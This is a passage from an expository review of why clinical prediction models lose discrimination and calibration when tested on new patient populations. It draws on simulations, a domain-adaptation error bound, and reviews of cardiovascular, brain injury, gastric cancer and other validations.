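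Austin and Steyerberg checked the formula on 9,298 people admitted to hospital in Ontario with a heart attack. For a model of death within 30 days with more than 30 predictors, it gave a C-statistic of 0.855, and the actual value was 0.853. It was less accurate for a model based on age alone (0.790 against 0.759), probably because age is further from a normal distribution.

### Weaker predictor effects

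Now suppose that s stays at 1 in the new population, but each predictor's true effect is half as strong as the model's weights imply. The averages of the two outcome groups are then 0.5 apart instead of 1, and the C-statistic is Φ(0.5/√2), or 0.64 again. This time the model's weights are wrong for the new population, and its calibration slope is 0.5. If a predicted 50% is correct, a predicted 90% corresponds to an actual probability of 75%, and a predicted 10% to 25%.

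The C-statistic alone can't distinguish the two situations. Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg (2010), in *External validity of risk models*, proposed benchmark values that can. The most useful is the model-based C-statistic, the value the model would reach in the new sample if all its predicted risks were correct. Calculating it requires only the new patients' predicted risks. Researchers can repeat the two-man calculation for every pair of patients, giving more weight to pairs in which exactly one person is likely to have the outcome. They can also simulate an outcome for each patient from the predicted risk, at least 100 times, and calculate the C-statistic from the simulated outcomes.

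| | Development sample | Narrower case mix | Weaker effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the linear predictor in each outcome group (s) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| True effects as a share of the model's weights | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Observed C-statistic | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Model-based C-statistic | 0.76 | 0.64 | About 0.76 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With the narrower case mix, the model-based value falls to 0.64 along with the observed one, so the patients' similarity to one another explains the whole loss. With the weaker effects, the predicted risks are spread as widely as before and, if they were correct, would rank patients about as well, with a model-based value of 0.76 when the outcome is uncommon. The gap between 0.76 and the observed 0.64 is the part of the loss that comes from wrong weights. When half the patients have the outcome, the model-based value is only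 slightly lower, at about 0.74.

### When the C-statistic holds steady or rises

These two causes can also cancel each other out. In *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) simulated single-predictor models 1,000 times under each set of conditions. When the new patients varied less and the predictor's effect was the same, the median C-statistic fell from 0.92 to 0.88, and the model-based value was 0.89 or 0.88, depending on the sample size. When the new patients varied more but the effect was a third weaker, the C-statistic stayed at 0.92. The model-based value was 0.96, so a correct model would have done better.

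The simulations also showed a weakness in a significance test that other researchers had proposed for judging transportability from the change in the C-statistic. The test flagged a problem in 18% to 39% of the samples with a narrower case mix, where the model was sound, but in only 1% to 3% of the samples with weaker effects, where it was not.

Nieboer and colleagues found the same tangle in real data on traumatic brain injury. They built a model of death within six months from age, pupil reactions and a score for movement, using one trial, and tested it on 14 other studies. Its C-statistic was 0.71 in the development sample and between 0.64 and 0.85 elsewhere. It was higher than 0.71 in eight of the 14 studies, usually because the patients varied more. Three studies had nearly identical results for different reasons:

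- In a study labelled SLIN, the observed value was 0.68 and the model-based value 0.69, so the patients' similarity accounted for almost all of the drop.
- In HIT II, the observed value was 0.69 but the model-based value was 0.77. The patients varied more than in the development sample, which should have made ranking easier, and the model's weights were wrong for them.
- In SAP, the values were 0.69 and 0.74, a milder version of the HIT II pattern.

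Correlation between predictors is another part of case mix, and papers seldom report it. Kundu, Mazumdar and Ferket (2017), in *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*, simulated populations of 100,000 people with two risk factors, each with an odds ratio for disease of 1.5 per standard deviation. Among populations that differed only in the correlation between the two factors, the C-statistic was 0.64 at a correlation of −0.2 and 0.68 at 0.4. With a positive correlation, people who score high on one factor tend to score high on the other, which spreads out the risks. If one factor raises the risk and the other lowers it, a positive correlation reduces the C-statistic instead.

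Kundu and colleagues then applied each population's model to the others. One model had a C-statistic of 0.575 in the population it was developed in and 0.810 in a population where one factor varied three times as much and both factors had stronger effects. Anyone who judged the model by its development sample would have rejected it. Its predictions in the new population would have been far too close to the average, because the ratio of the effects implies a calibration slope of about 2.2, although Kundu and colleagues did not measure calibration.

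Their simulation includes a model whose C-statistic fell from 0.789 in the population it was developed in to a reported 0.587 in another. The true figure must be below 0.5, because both factors lower risk in the second population while the model treats them as raising it, so it ranks people backwards. The reported value appears to be 1 minus the correct value of 0.413. A clearer example is the same model's fall to 0.570 in a population where both factors raised risk, but much more weakly.

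### A different baseline risk

Two patients with identical predictors can have different risks because they live in different places, for example if one country has more of the disease for reasons the model does not capture. In a logistic model, the simplest such difference is a change in the constant, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount. If the odds double, a predicted risk of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) corresponds to a true risk of 18% (odds of 2 to 9), and a predicted 50% corresponds to 67%. The order of the patients does not change, so the C-statistic may not reveal the error.

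*Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* tested American and Chinese models of future high blood pressure on 17,852 participants in the HUNT study, a Norwegian health survey. The American Framingham model had a C-statistic of about 0.79 and ranked people by risk as well as newly built models did. But it overestimated their risk so much that its net benefit was negative at higher decision thresholds, meaning that using it at those thresholds would have been worse than treating nobody. A simple recalibration that preserved the ranking removed most of the problem.

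*External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* describes a similar case with a model of lung inflammation after radiotherapy. The model's C-statistic was 0.708 in the development sample and 0.718 in another 100 patients, and its calibration slope was close to 1. But the new patients had the complication less often, with odds about a third of those predicted, so a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to an actual risk of roughly 26%. With only 100 patients, the C-statistic could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.58 to 0.83, so the evidence that the model still ranked patients well is weaker than the evidence that it was poorly calibrated.

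### Predicting from causes and predicting from consequences

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) uses the direction of cause and effect to predict whether a new case mix will harm ranking or calibration. Prognostic models mostly predict an outcome from its causes, such as a heart attack from age and cholesterol, while diagnostic models mostly predict a disease from its effects, such as pneumonia from a fever. The paper treats a shift in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the process that turns causes into effects stays the same.

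For a heart attack model, a shift means more old people or more people with high cholesterol. The risk at a given age and cholesterol level does not change, so a well calibrated model stays calibrated, but its C-statistic changes with the spread of the patients' risks. For a pneumonia model, a shift means more people with pneumonia. The disease causes fever as often as before, so the C-statistic does not change. But a patient with a fever is more likely to have pneumonia than the model predicts, so calibration worsens.

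In van Amsterdam's simulation of diagnosis, a test result averages 1 in people with a disease and 0 in people without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. By the formula above, its C-statistic is 0.76 whether 20% or 50% of the patients have the disease. But a model built where 20% have it badly underestimates risk where 50% do. The odds of disease are four times as high there, so a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has a true risk of 50%.

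Van Amsterdam looked for this pattern in 1,170 validations of 342 cardiovascular models from a registry. The relative change in the C-statistic between development and validation varied about eight times as much among prognostic models as among diagnostic ones, which fits the theory. But the comparison is weak because only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models. The registry also had no calibration figures, so Van Amsterdam could not use it to test the other half of the claim.

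Real models also mix causes and consequences of the outcome. In the thrombosis model, the D-dimer result and the swollen calf are consequences of a clot, while cancer, surgery and oral contraceptives help to cause one. The model's C-statistic and calibration both varied across the three samples on which Debray and colleagues tested it.

The simulations in *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment* support the theory on calibration. Models that predicted impairment from its causes kept their calibration better in altered populations than models that predicted it from its consequences. However, the models based on consequences often had a higher C-statistic outside their development setting.

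If van Amsterdam is right, a real shift in case mix should normally change either discrimination or calibration. If both stay the same in a validation, that suggests the new patients hardly differed from the original ones, in which case the validation tested little more than reproducibility.

### Unmeasured causes

The claim that prognostic models stay calibrated depends on the assumption that causes missing from the model are equally common everywhere. In *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025) think this assumption is usually unrealistic. They analyse a single yes/no marker, the gene variant APOE ε4, which raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and sort all other causes, which are unmeasured, into two groups.

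In this scheme, a person develops Alzheimer's only if they have all the required causes plus either the variant or another cause that can take its place. The figures below are partly invented and assume that the required causes, the variant and the alternatives are independent.

| | Original population | New population |
|---|---|---|
| People with the variant | 25% | 30% |
| People with the required causes | 30% | 40% |
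| People with an alternative cause | 15% | 20% |
| Risk for carriers | 30% | 40% |
| Risk for non-carriers | 4.5% | 8% |
| Share who develop the disease | 10.9% | 17.6% |

A carrier's risk equals the frequency of the required causes, and a non-carrier's risk is that frequency multiplied by the frequency of the alternatives (0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5%). The biology is identical in both populations, but a model that assigns a 30% risk to carriers and 4.5% to non-carriers is wrong for both groups in the new population. It predicts that about 12% of people there will develop the disease, but 17.6% will.

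The variant's measured odds ratio for Alzheimer's also falls, from 9.1 in the original population to 7.7 in the new one. This is one way a predictor's effect can differ between groups even though the predictor itself has not changed. The model ranks people only slightly less well, with its C-statistic falling from 0.75 to 0.73, and most of the loss in accuracy is in calibration.

The original risks carry over exactly only if the required and alternative causes are equally common in both populations, so that the disease differs in frequency only because the variant does. Sadatsafavi and colleagues apply this condition to QRISK3, a British heart-risk model with up to 22 predictors. They question whether, even with that many predictors, it is plausible that diet, environment and access to care are the same in every country where doctors might use the model.

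The usual correction, which adjusts for how common the outcome is in the new population, assumes that the marker's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who carry the variant) and specificity (the share of people without the disease who don't carry it) stay the same. In the example, it raises the carriers' estimated risk to 43%, above the true 40%. Sadatsafavi and colleagues simulated 10,000 pairs of populations under each of several assumptions about which causes varied, and no single method of applying a marker to a new population was best under all of them. Their deliberately simple simulation has one marker and no measurement error, so it shows how calibration can fail but not how often it does.

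### Different measurements

A model's coefficients apply to predictors as the developers measured them. Body weight might come from a scale in a research study but from the patient's own estimate in a clinic, and a research nurse may average several blood pressure readings where a doctor takes one. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated the effects of such differences in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, using the same kind of patients throughout so that only the measurements changed.

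When the new setting differed only in having noisier measurements, the average C-statistic of a one-predictor model fell from 0.745 to 0.655, and the typical calibration slope was 0.38. Noise spreads out the recorded values, so the model predicts more extreme risks than the patients have. When the measurements were instead noisier during development, the C-statistic rose from 0.655 to 0.745, but the slope was 3.1. The model had learned a small weight for the noisy predictor, which was too small for the better measurements, so a predicted risk of 60% corresponded to an actual risk of about 78%.

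Measurement noise that was equally bad in both settings did not harm calibration (the slope was 1), and the C-statistic was the same in both. A monitor that reads slightly high for everybody inflates all the predicted risks but does not change their ranking. The performance of models with two predictors fell less when one of them was measured consistently.

A validation study can miss the loss of accuracy that occurs when predictors are measured differently in practice. For example, if researchers measure body mass index with the same care in the development and validation studies, the results give little indication of how the model will perform in clinics where patients report their own weight. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* (Luijken, Song and Groenwold, 2022) proposes estimating the likely loss of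 accuracy beforehand, and illustrates this with a model of type 2 diabetes.

Outcomes can differ in the same way. If a hospital's records miss half of the deaths that happen after discharge, a correct model will seem to predict too many deaths. Its ranking of patients may also look slightly worse, because some patients it rightly placed at high risk are recorded as survivors.

In intensive care, the timing of measurements can help predict outcomes, since staff check on patients more often when worried about them. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested whether models that use this information stay accurate in other settings. Pike trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care records, using 7,762 patients from one institution, and tested them on 21,682 later patients there and on 43,878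 patients from 204 other hospitals.

| Information in the model | C-statistic, same institution later | C-statistic, 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus trends and variability | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus timing and frequency of measurements | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends in the patients' condition improved predictions everywhere. The timing of measurements helped only at the original institution, probably because measurement habits differ more between hospitals than physiology does. The differences were small, but they agreed with Pike's main measure, log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions.

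Pike also deleted measurements at random and tested models built on complete records from the multi-hospital group. With a quarter of the measurements left, the models that used timing did worse than those that ignored it. Retraining on equally thinned records restored the advantage of using timing, so the timing still carried information and the loss came from the mismatch between training and test records. The retrained models did worse on complete records.

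When Pike instead trained on the many hospitals, the benefit of timing carried over to the single institution, even with the training sample cut to 7,762 patients. Variety in how hospitals take measurements may matter more for training than the number of patients, although the two groups of hospitals also differed in other ways.

### Selection into the sample

The effect of selecting records for a development sample on a model's accuracy depends on the basis for selection. Researchers sometimes choose a population simply because its data are available, which *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* lists as one reason why models fail in the people they were meant for.

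Selection on a characteristic that the model includes, such as age, does the least harm. It makes the case mix narrower or wider but need not change the risk for people with the same characteristics. However, Van Amsterdam's proof that calibration survives applies only when the new population contains no kinds of people missing from the development sample. A model built on people aged 40 to 69 will produce a risk for someone aged 85, but that prediction assumes that the effect of age continues in the same way.

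Selecting people on something the model leaves out does more damage. Van Amsterdam's example is a blood test for a sexually transmitted infection, used first in the general public and then in an HIV clinic, whose patients have all had such an infection before and are more likely to have another. Suppose the test detects 90% of infections and wrongly flags 10% of uninfected people. If 5% of the public is infected, a positive result means a 32% chance of infection. If 20% of the clinic's patients are infected, it means a 69% chance. The test separates infected from uninfected people equally well in both places, but a model that still reports 32% in the clinic gives less than half the true probability.

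Selection on several predictors at once can create correlations between them. If a hospital admits only patients with severe symptoms or a dangerous test result, any admitted patient without severe symptoms must have the dangerous result. The two therefore tend to be negatively correlated among admitted patients, even if they are unrelated in the wider population. This kind of negative correlation reduced the C-statistic in simulations by Kundu and colleagues.

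*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) used data from six groups of surgical patients and found that calibration worsened as the development and validation groups grew more different. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) grouped new patients by their similarity to the development sample. In several settings, the model performed poorly overall but did as well in some subgroups as internal validation had suggested.

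### A bound on the error

Machine learning theory has a general result about how error in one population relates to error in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider rules that sort cases into two classes, such as clot and no clot. Developers choose a rule h from some family of rules using data from a source population S, and then apply it to a target population T. Leaving aside a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, the result is

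ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of people whom the rule misclassifies in the source and target populations.
- d(S, T) is a distance between the populations. For any two rules in the family, compare how often they disagree with each other in S and in T. Half of d is the largest gap between those two rates that any pair of rules can produce.
- λ is the error of the best single rule for both populations, found by adding its error in S to its error in T.

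A model's error in the new population is at most its error in the old one, plus a penalty for how much the people in the two populations differ, plus a penalty for how far the two populations need different prediction rules.

The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h*. In the target population, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½ d higher than in the source. In the source, h and h* can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

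Estimating the distance requires no outcome data from the new population. Ben-David and colleagues show that researchers can estimate a distance of this type by training a classifier to tell the two populations apart, which is the idea behind the membership model. The estimate equals 2 × (1 − the sum of the classifier's error rates in the two samples), so a classifier that is wrong half the time in both gives a distance of 0. Measuring λ, which would reflect a changed relation between predictors and outcome, does require outcomes from the new population.

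Suppose a rule misclassifies 20% of people in the source, λ is 5%, and the best classifier of the right type for telling the two populations apart is wrong about 45% of the people in each sample. The distance is then 0.2, and the error in the target is at most 20 + 10 + 5 = 35%. If that classifier is wrong about only 30% of people, the distance is 0.8 and the bound rises to 65%, which is above the 50% error expected from tossing a coin. The bound can therefore be uninformative even when the populations are only moderately easy to tell apart.

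Even an informative bound limits only how much the error can change, not in which direction, so it does not prove that accuracy must fall. In the 35% example, the error in the target could be 35%, 20% or 10%. The theorem also holds with the two populations swapped, since neither d nor λ depends on which one comes first. Swapping them shows that the error in the target is at least 20 − 10 − 5 = 5%.

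A population very unlike the training sample may well be easier to predict. If a rule misclassifies 30% of borderline patients and 2% of clear ones, its error rate is 16% where half the patients are borderline and under 5% where a tenth are. The thrombosis model, too, had its highest C-statistic among hospital patients.

Accuracy usually falls because developers choose the weights that suit the development sample. When predictors relate differently to the outcome elsewhere, those weights are more likely to perform worse than better. In simulations by Kundu and colleagues, no imported model ranked a population better than the model fitted to that population. Van Amsterdam points out that if a perfectly calibrated model's calibration changes, it can only get worse. Case mix is the main exception, because new patients can as easily vary more as less. If they vary enough, a model's C-statistic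 can rise even when its risk estimates have become less accurate.

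## What reviews of published external validations found

In theory, a model's accuracy in new patients can rise or fall. Finding out how often it falls, and by how much, requires a large number of validations. The biggest collection covers heart and blood vessel disease. Researchers at Tufts Medical Center in Boston keep a registry of cardiovascular prediction models, which held 1,382 models published between 1990 and 2015. In March 2017 they searched the articles citing these models for any that had tested one on other patients. *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* describes the results.

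### How many models anyone has tested

The Tufts team found 2,030 external validations in 413 papers, an average of 1.5 per model. The average is misleading because one version of the heart surgery model EuroSCORE had 94 validations, while 807 of the models (58%) had none. About half of the other 575 had only one. The count is also generous because it includes tests that developers ran on a later or geographically separate part of their own data, though it excludes tests on a random split of the original data.

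External validation is also uncommon in research on gastric cancer and kidney disease. Feng, May and colleagues (2019), in *Prognostic Models for Predicting Overall Survival in Patients with Primary Gastric Cancer*, found 101 models, 81 of which had no external validation. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, reviewed 169 studies of artificial intelligence for kidney disease published since 2021. Only 21 included an external test, 17 at another institution or place and four on an independent cohort. In 122 of the studies, the "prediction" was a classification of disease that the patient already had. Suleiman and colleagues also warn that models built repeatedly on the same small public data sets can reach near-perfect scores, while more varied cohorts usually produce lower ones. They searched only one database,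 so they may have missed some studies.

Among the gastric cancer models, those with larger development samples and higher C-statistics were more likely to have been externally validated, so published validations may describe better models than the untested majority. But a high C-statistic is sometimes partly luck, and a C-statistic raised by luck tends to drop more on new data, so it is hard to say whether this selection makes the typical published drop too small or too large.

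### The size of the loss

The Tufts team measured each loss as a percentage of the part of the C-statistic above 0.5, since 0.5 is what guessing achieves:

change = (C in the new sample − C in development) / (C in development − 0.5) × 100%

A C-statistic of 0.50 is no better than chance, so a model that falls from 0.70 to 0.60 has lost half of its ability to rank patients. By this measure, the thrombosis model lost 10% in its first validation sample, where its C-statistic fell from 0.79 to 0.76, and gained 21% among hospital patients, where it reached 0.85. The same absolute fall is a larger relative loss for a weak model. A fall of 0.03 removes 30% of the ranking ability of a model with a C-statistic of 0.60, but less than 8% for a model with 0.90.

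The median change among the cardiovascular models was −11.1%, which would lower a C-statistic of 0.80 to about 0.77. The middle half of the results ranged from a loss of 32.4% to a gain of 2.7%. The team could compare the two C-statistics in 1,147 validations. In 352 of these (31%), the model ranked the new patients at least as well as the original ones, and in 35 it lost more than 80% of its ranking ability.

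Some of this spread is due to chance. The median validation had 861 patients and 68 outcomes. By a standard formula, a model whose true C-statistic is 0.73 would score anywhere from about 0.66 to 0.80 in a sample with those numbers. But chance does not easily explain the wider ranges among the most tested models. EuroSCORE's C-statistic ranged from 0.48 to 0.90 across its validations, and almost all of the ten most tested models ranged from nearly useless to excellent. The Tufts team concluded that the result of a single validation, good or bad, is a poor predictor of the next.

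### Grading how similar the patients were

Reviewers of published papers rarely have the data that a membership model requires, so the Tufts team relied on clinical judgement. They had planned one grading scheme for all diseases but gave it up after discussing a model they had tested on a trial of heart attack survivors. Too much depended on details specific to the disease, such as whether patients were having a heart attack, had had one in the past month, or had recovered from one long ago.

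Cardiologists and senior trainees therefore wrote separate criteria for each of the ten most studied conditions. The criteria generally covered where the researchers had recruited the patients, who could take part, what treatment they received, in which period, and how long the follow-up lasted. Two clinicians graded each pair of samples independently. They did not know the model's original C-statistic or how common the outcome was in either sample. The grades were:

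- Closely related: a part of the developers' own data, set aside by time or place instead of at random.
- Related: a different data set with no clinically relevant difference in entry criteria, setting or patient characteristics.
- Distantly related: a different data set with at least one such difference.

The team excluded 156 validations in which the new patients had a different condition altogether.

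| Relatedness | Validations | Median C-statistic in the new sample | Median change | Middle half of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 123 | 0.78 | −3.7% | −13.2% to +3.1% |
| Related | 862 | 0.75 | −9.0% | −27.6% to +3.9% |
| Distantly related | 717 | 0.70 | −17.2% | −42.3% to 0% |

The median loss roughly doubles with each step away from the development sample. For a model with an initial C-statistic of 0.80, the three losses would give values of about 0.79, 0.77 and 0.75. The losses also vary more as the patients become less similar. In distantly related samples, a quarter of the models lost nothing and another quarter lost more than 42%. Alpers and Westphal found a similar increase in variation in the International Stroke Trial.

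The clinical differences behind a "distantly related" grade can look minor. One model predicting death after a heart attack came from a trial in which every patient received a clot-dissolving drug. It lost 24% of its ranking ability when the Tufts team tested it on another heart attack trial, which patients could join after leaving hospital and in which fewer than half had received such a drug. The team also gives the example of a model predicting death within 30 days that is built on emergency department patients and tested on patients already admitted to a ward. Many of the deaths happen in the first day or two, so the two groups face different risks even though both have had heart attacks.

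The step from "closely related" to "related" needs some caution because more than the patients changes. A closely related sample comes by definition from the developers' own data, so the measurements usually follow the same protocol and the developers usually test the model themselves. Validations published in the same paper as the model had results 9.8% better than those by unconnected authors, and the Tufts team suspects that developers' stake in their model's reputation affects the results. This difference shrank and lost statistical significance when the team analysed several factors together, whereas relatedness remained associated with the loss. The step from "related" to "distantly related" is easier to interpret because both grades involve a separate data set, and the loss still nearly doubles there.

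Even so, the grades don't separate the loss caused by a narrower case mix from the loss caused by wrong weights, and the published papers seldom gave enough information to do so.

### The Tufts team's own tests on trial participants

To get round these gaps, the Tufts team ran its own validations. In *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) used patient records from 17 clinical trials. They started with 674 registry models in three areas: heart attack and unstable angina, heart failure, and the first onset of cardiovascular disease. They could apply only 104 to any of the trials, usually because a trial had not recorded a characteristic the model required. This gave 158 model-trial pairs.

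Publication bias affects this study less than it affects a literature review, because the team analysed every suitable pair, whatever the result. But the team could include only trials whose data it could obtain, most of which dated from earlier eras of treatment, and models needing unusual measurements were left out. The results therefore describe a convenience sample, not cardiovascular models in general.

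None of the models had been developed on data from the trials, so no pair of model and trial was closely related. The table gives medians, including the median model-based C-statistic, which reflects the effect of case mix alone.

| | Related | Distantly related | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validations | 57 | 101 | 158 |
| C-statistic in development | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Model-based C-statistic in the trial | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
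| Observed C-statistic in the trial | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Loss of ranking ability since development | 30% | 55% | 49% |
| Calibration slope | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Average calibration error, as a share of the outcome rate | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The median C-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.64, so the typical model lost about half its ability to rank patients. Gulati and colleagues attribute about half of that loss to the trials' narrower case mix and the rest to the models. In the related trials, case mix accounted for about two thirds of the loss. These shares are approximate, partly because 47 of the 158 pairs had no published development C-statistic.

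The model-based C-statistic was almost the same in related trials (0.69) as in distantly related ones (0.68), so patients' predicted risks were about equally spread out in both. A narrower case mix therefore cannot explain why the models did so much worse in the distantly related trials. The models' weights must have suited those patients less well. The median loss was 11% in related trials and 33% in distantly related ones when measured against the model-based value instead of the development value. This comparison is better evidence for the effect of relatedness than the registry's figures because it largely removes the effect of case mix.

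A mixture of diseases could still have produced the pattern, if the distantly related pairs happened to involve models that are harder to transfer. The breakdown by condition in *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation:

- Heart attack and unstable angina models lost 19% in related trials and 29% in distantly related ones. Their median C-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.70, and the model-based value was 0.71, so nearly all of the fall came from case mix.
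- Models of a first cardiovascular illness lost 42% in related trials and 67% in distantly related ones.
- Models for chronic heart failure lost 55% overall and did no better in related trials. Only five of their 28 pairs were related, too few to say much.

The losses are far greater than those in the published validations, where the median loss was 9.0% for related samples and 17.2% for distantly related ones. The narrow entry rules of trials explain much of the difference. Changes in treatment since the older trials and authors' reluctance to publish disappointing validations may explain some of the rest. The Tufts team accepts that more recent and varied cohorts might have produced smaller losses.

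Calibration slopes were available for 132 of the pairs. If a predicted risk of 10% is correct, a predicted risk of 30% corresponds to an actual risk of about 24% with the median slope of 0.77 in related trials, and about 20% with the slope of 0.59 in distantly related trials. The models exaggerated the differences in risk between patients in both settings, and more so where the patients were less like those in the development sample.

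The average calibration error did not follow this pattern. It was about half of the outcome rate in both groups, so in a trial where 10% of patients had the outcome, the typical prediction was off by around five percentage points. This may be because the error depends heavily on baseline risk, and the clinicians who graded relatedness did not know the outcome rates. Correcting the constant alone removed more than half of the average error. Errors of this size matter to patients, because in 110 of the 132 evaluations, using the model was worse than treating everyone or treating no one at one or more of three decision thresholds.

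### Whether badly built models explain the loss

Overfitting and other faults in how developers built the models might account for much of what the reviews found. To check, the Tufts team used a short version of PROBAST, a checklist for judging whether flaws in a study have distorted a model's apparent accuracy. The short version has six items, including the number of outcomes per predictor, the handling of missing data and whether the developers corrected for overfitting. A model with a fault on any one item is rated at high risk of bias.

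Of the 556 models assessed, 529 were at high risk of bias and 20 at low risk. The median loss was 12% for the high-risk models and 0.9% for the low-risk ones. After adjustment for other factors, the gap was 17 percentage points (confidence interval 6.6 to 28). The gap was similar in more and less closely related samples, which suggests that a model's quality and the similarity of the patients matter separately. But the low-risk group is small, and the high-risk group contains 95% of the models, from those with one fault to those with six.

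Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues (2022), in *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model*, examined the same question for models that predict recovery from moderate or severe brain injury. They collected 245 external validations of 18 models and graded relatedness by setting, entry criteria, and how and when researchers measured the outcome. They judged 35 validations related, 45 moderately related and 164 (67%) distantly related. Because they had few models and most validations fell into one grade, they did not compare losses across grades and instead compared the models by risk of bias.

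| Risk of bias in development | Median C-statistic in development | Median C-statistic in validation | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.78 | 0.80 | +8% |
| Unclear | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0% |
| High | 0.86 | 0.79 | −18% |

The high-risk models looked best in development, but in new patients they were no better than the low-risk models, with almost the same accuracy. Much of their drop in accuracy occurred because their development results had been too good. Comparing the size of the drops could therefore mislead a doctor choosing between models.

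The low-risk models improved slightly even though most validations in the review used distantly related patients. This is evidence against any general rule that models are less accurate in people unlike their training sample, but it comes from only four models in two development studies. The IMPACT family of models accounts for 127 of the 245 validations, so the 8% gain mostly reflects how that family performed.

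Case mix probably also contributed. Models built on an observational cohort and tested on a trial lost about 18 percentage points more than models tested on the same type of study they came from. Models built on a trial and tested on a cohort did about as well as those tested on the same type of study. Retel Helmrich and colleagues attributed this to the greater variety of patients in cohorts, which fits what Nieboer and colleagues found with their own brain injury model.

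### Reviews of other diseases

The gastric cancer models seem to have typically lost about as much discrimination as the cardiovascular ones. Feng and colleagues report a median fall in the C-statistic of 0.029, with results from a gain of 0.044 to a loss of 0.290. The Tufts figures are percentages of the part of the C-statistic above 0.5, so they are not directly comparable. The median C-statistic in the gastric cancer validations was 0.770, so a typical model probably started near 0.80. A fall of 0.029 from there is a loss of about 10% on the Tufts scale, almost the same as the median loss in the cardiovascular registry.

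The conditions for the gastric cancer models were also fairly favourable, since 22 of the 32 validations appeared in the paper that introduced the model. The validations covered only 20 models, and five did not report discrimination.

*Prediction models for mortality in patients with acute on chronic liver failure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed models for people with chronic liver disease whose liver suddenly fails. It reported 1,417 validations of 75 models, counting each combination of a model, a group of patients and a time point as one validation. The patients came from only 241 cohorts, so each cohort contributed about six validations on average. Around three quarters of the cohorts each came from a single hospital, and 51 of the models had fewer than three validation cohorts at any one time point.

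The review does not compare the models' accuracy in new patients with their accuracy in development, so it cannot show how much accuracy they lost, but it does allow a comparison between kinds of patients. The COSSH models were developed in patients whose liver failure was related to hepatitis B. Their pooled C-statistics for short-term death were above 0.80 in such patients and slightly lower in patients with other causes. CLIF-C ACLF, a rival score, was developed in a cohort with many causes of liver disease, and its C-statistics varied less across the groups. Song and colleagues think this is probably because its development sample was more varied, and Pike's intensive care models also transferred better when their training data came from many hospitals. The evidence is weak, though, because the scores also use different predictors and two thirds of the cohorts consisted of hepatitis B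 patients.

A review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* covers 28 studies, with 60,796 patients, of models that predict a body temperature below 36 °C during surgery. Yesil's (2026) summary, *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation*, gives a pooled C-statistic of 0.84 in both the development data and internal validation, and 0.76 in external validation, a loss of about 24% on the Tufts scale.

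Yesil blames overfitting, but overfitting should already have lowered the C-statistic in internal validation, and it did not. If the internal validations were sound, differences between hospitals are a more likely cause. However, the three pooled values may come from different sets of models, so the 24% is not the loss of any particular model. Most of the studies used past records from a single hospital, and many of the models relied on information collected during the operation, which a doctor could not have had beforehand.

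### The missing evidence on calibration

Nearly all of these results concern ranking, because published validations often omit calibration or report only a p-value for it. In the cardiovascular registry, 53% of the 1,846 validations that the Tufts team analysed reported some check of calibration. The most common was the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which gives only a p-value. Gulati and colleagues point out that this value tends to be large in small samples and small in large ones, so it is a poor measure of how wrong the predicted risks are. Of the 1,382 models, 1,182 (86%) had no published information on calibration in new patients.

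The other reviews found that calibration was also missing from 24 of the 32 gastric cancer validations and from 90% of the 1,417 liver failure validations, and that only 12 of the 169 kidney disease studies assessed it. Eight of the 18 brain injury models had a published calibration intercept and slope from an external test. The slopes ranged from 0.71, where predictions were too extreme, to 2.5, where they were much too moderate.

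The evidence linking relatedness to calibration therefore comes mainly from the 132 pairs that Gulati and colleagues evaluated, and a review based on C-statistics can miss a serious failure, such as EuroSCORE's growing overestimation of risk in Britain and Ireland.

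## Experiments that train a model on some trials and test it on another

Reviews of published validations mix the effect of unfamiliar patients with the effects of different measurements, different research teams and publication bias. Researchers who hold the individual records of several clinical trials can avoid much of this mixing if the trials studied the same disease with the same rating scales. They build a model on one trial and test it unchanged on each of the others, or they use internal-external cross-validation, repeatedly building the model on all the trials but one and testing it on the one left out.

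The trials measured their patients in nearly the same way, so when a model trained on one trial is less accurate on another, the loss comes mostly from differences between people and settings, or from overfitting. Cross-validation inside each trial can estimate the overfitting.

### Five schizophrenia trials

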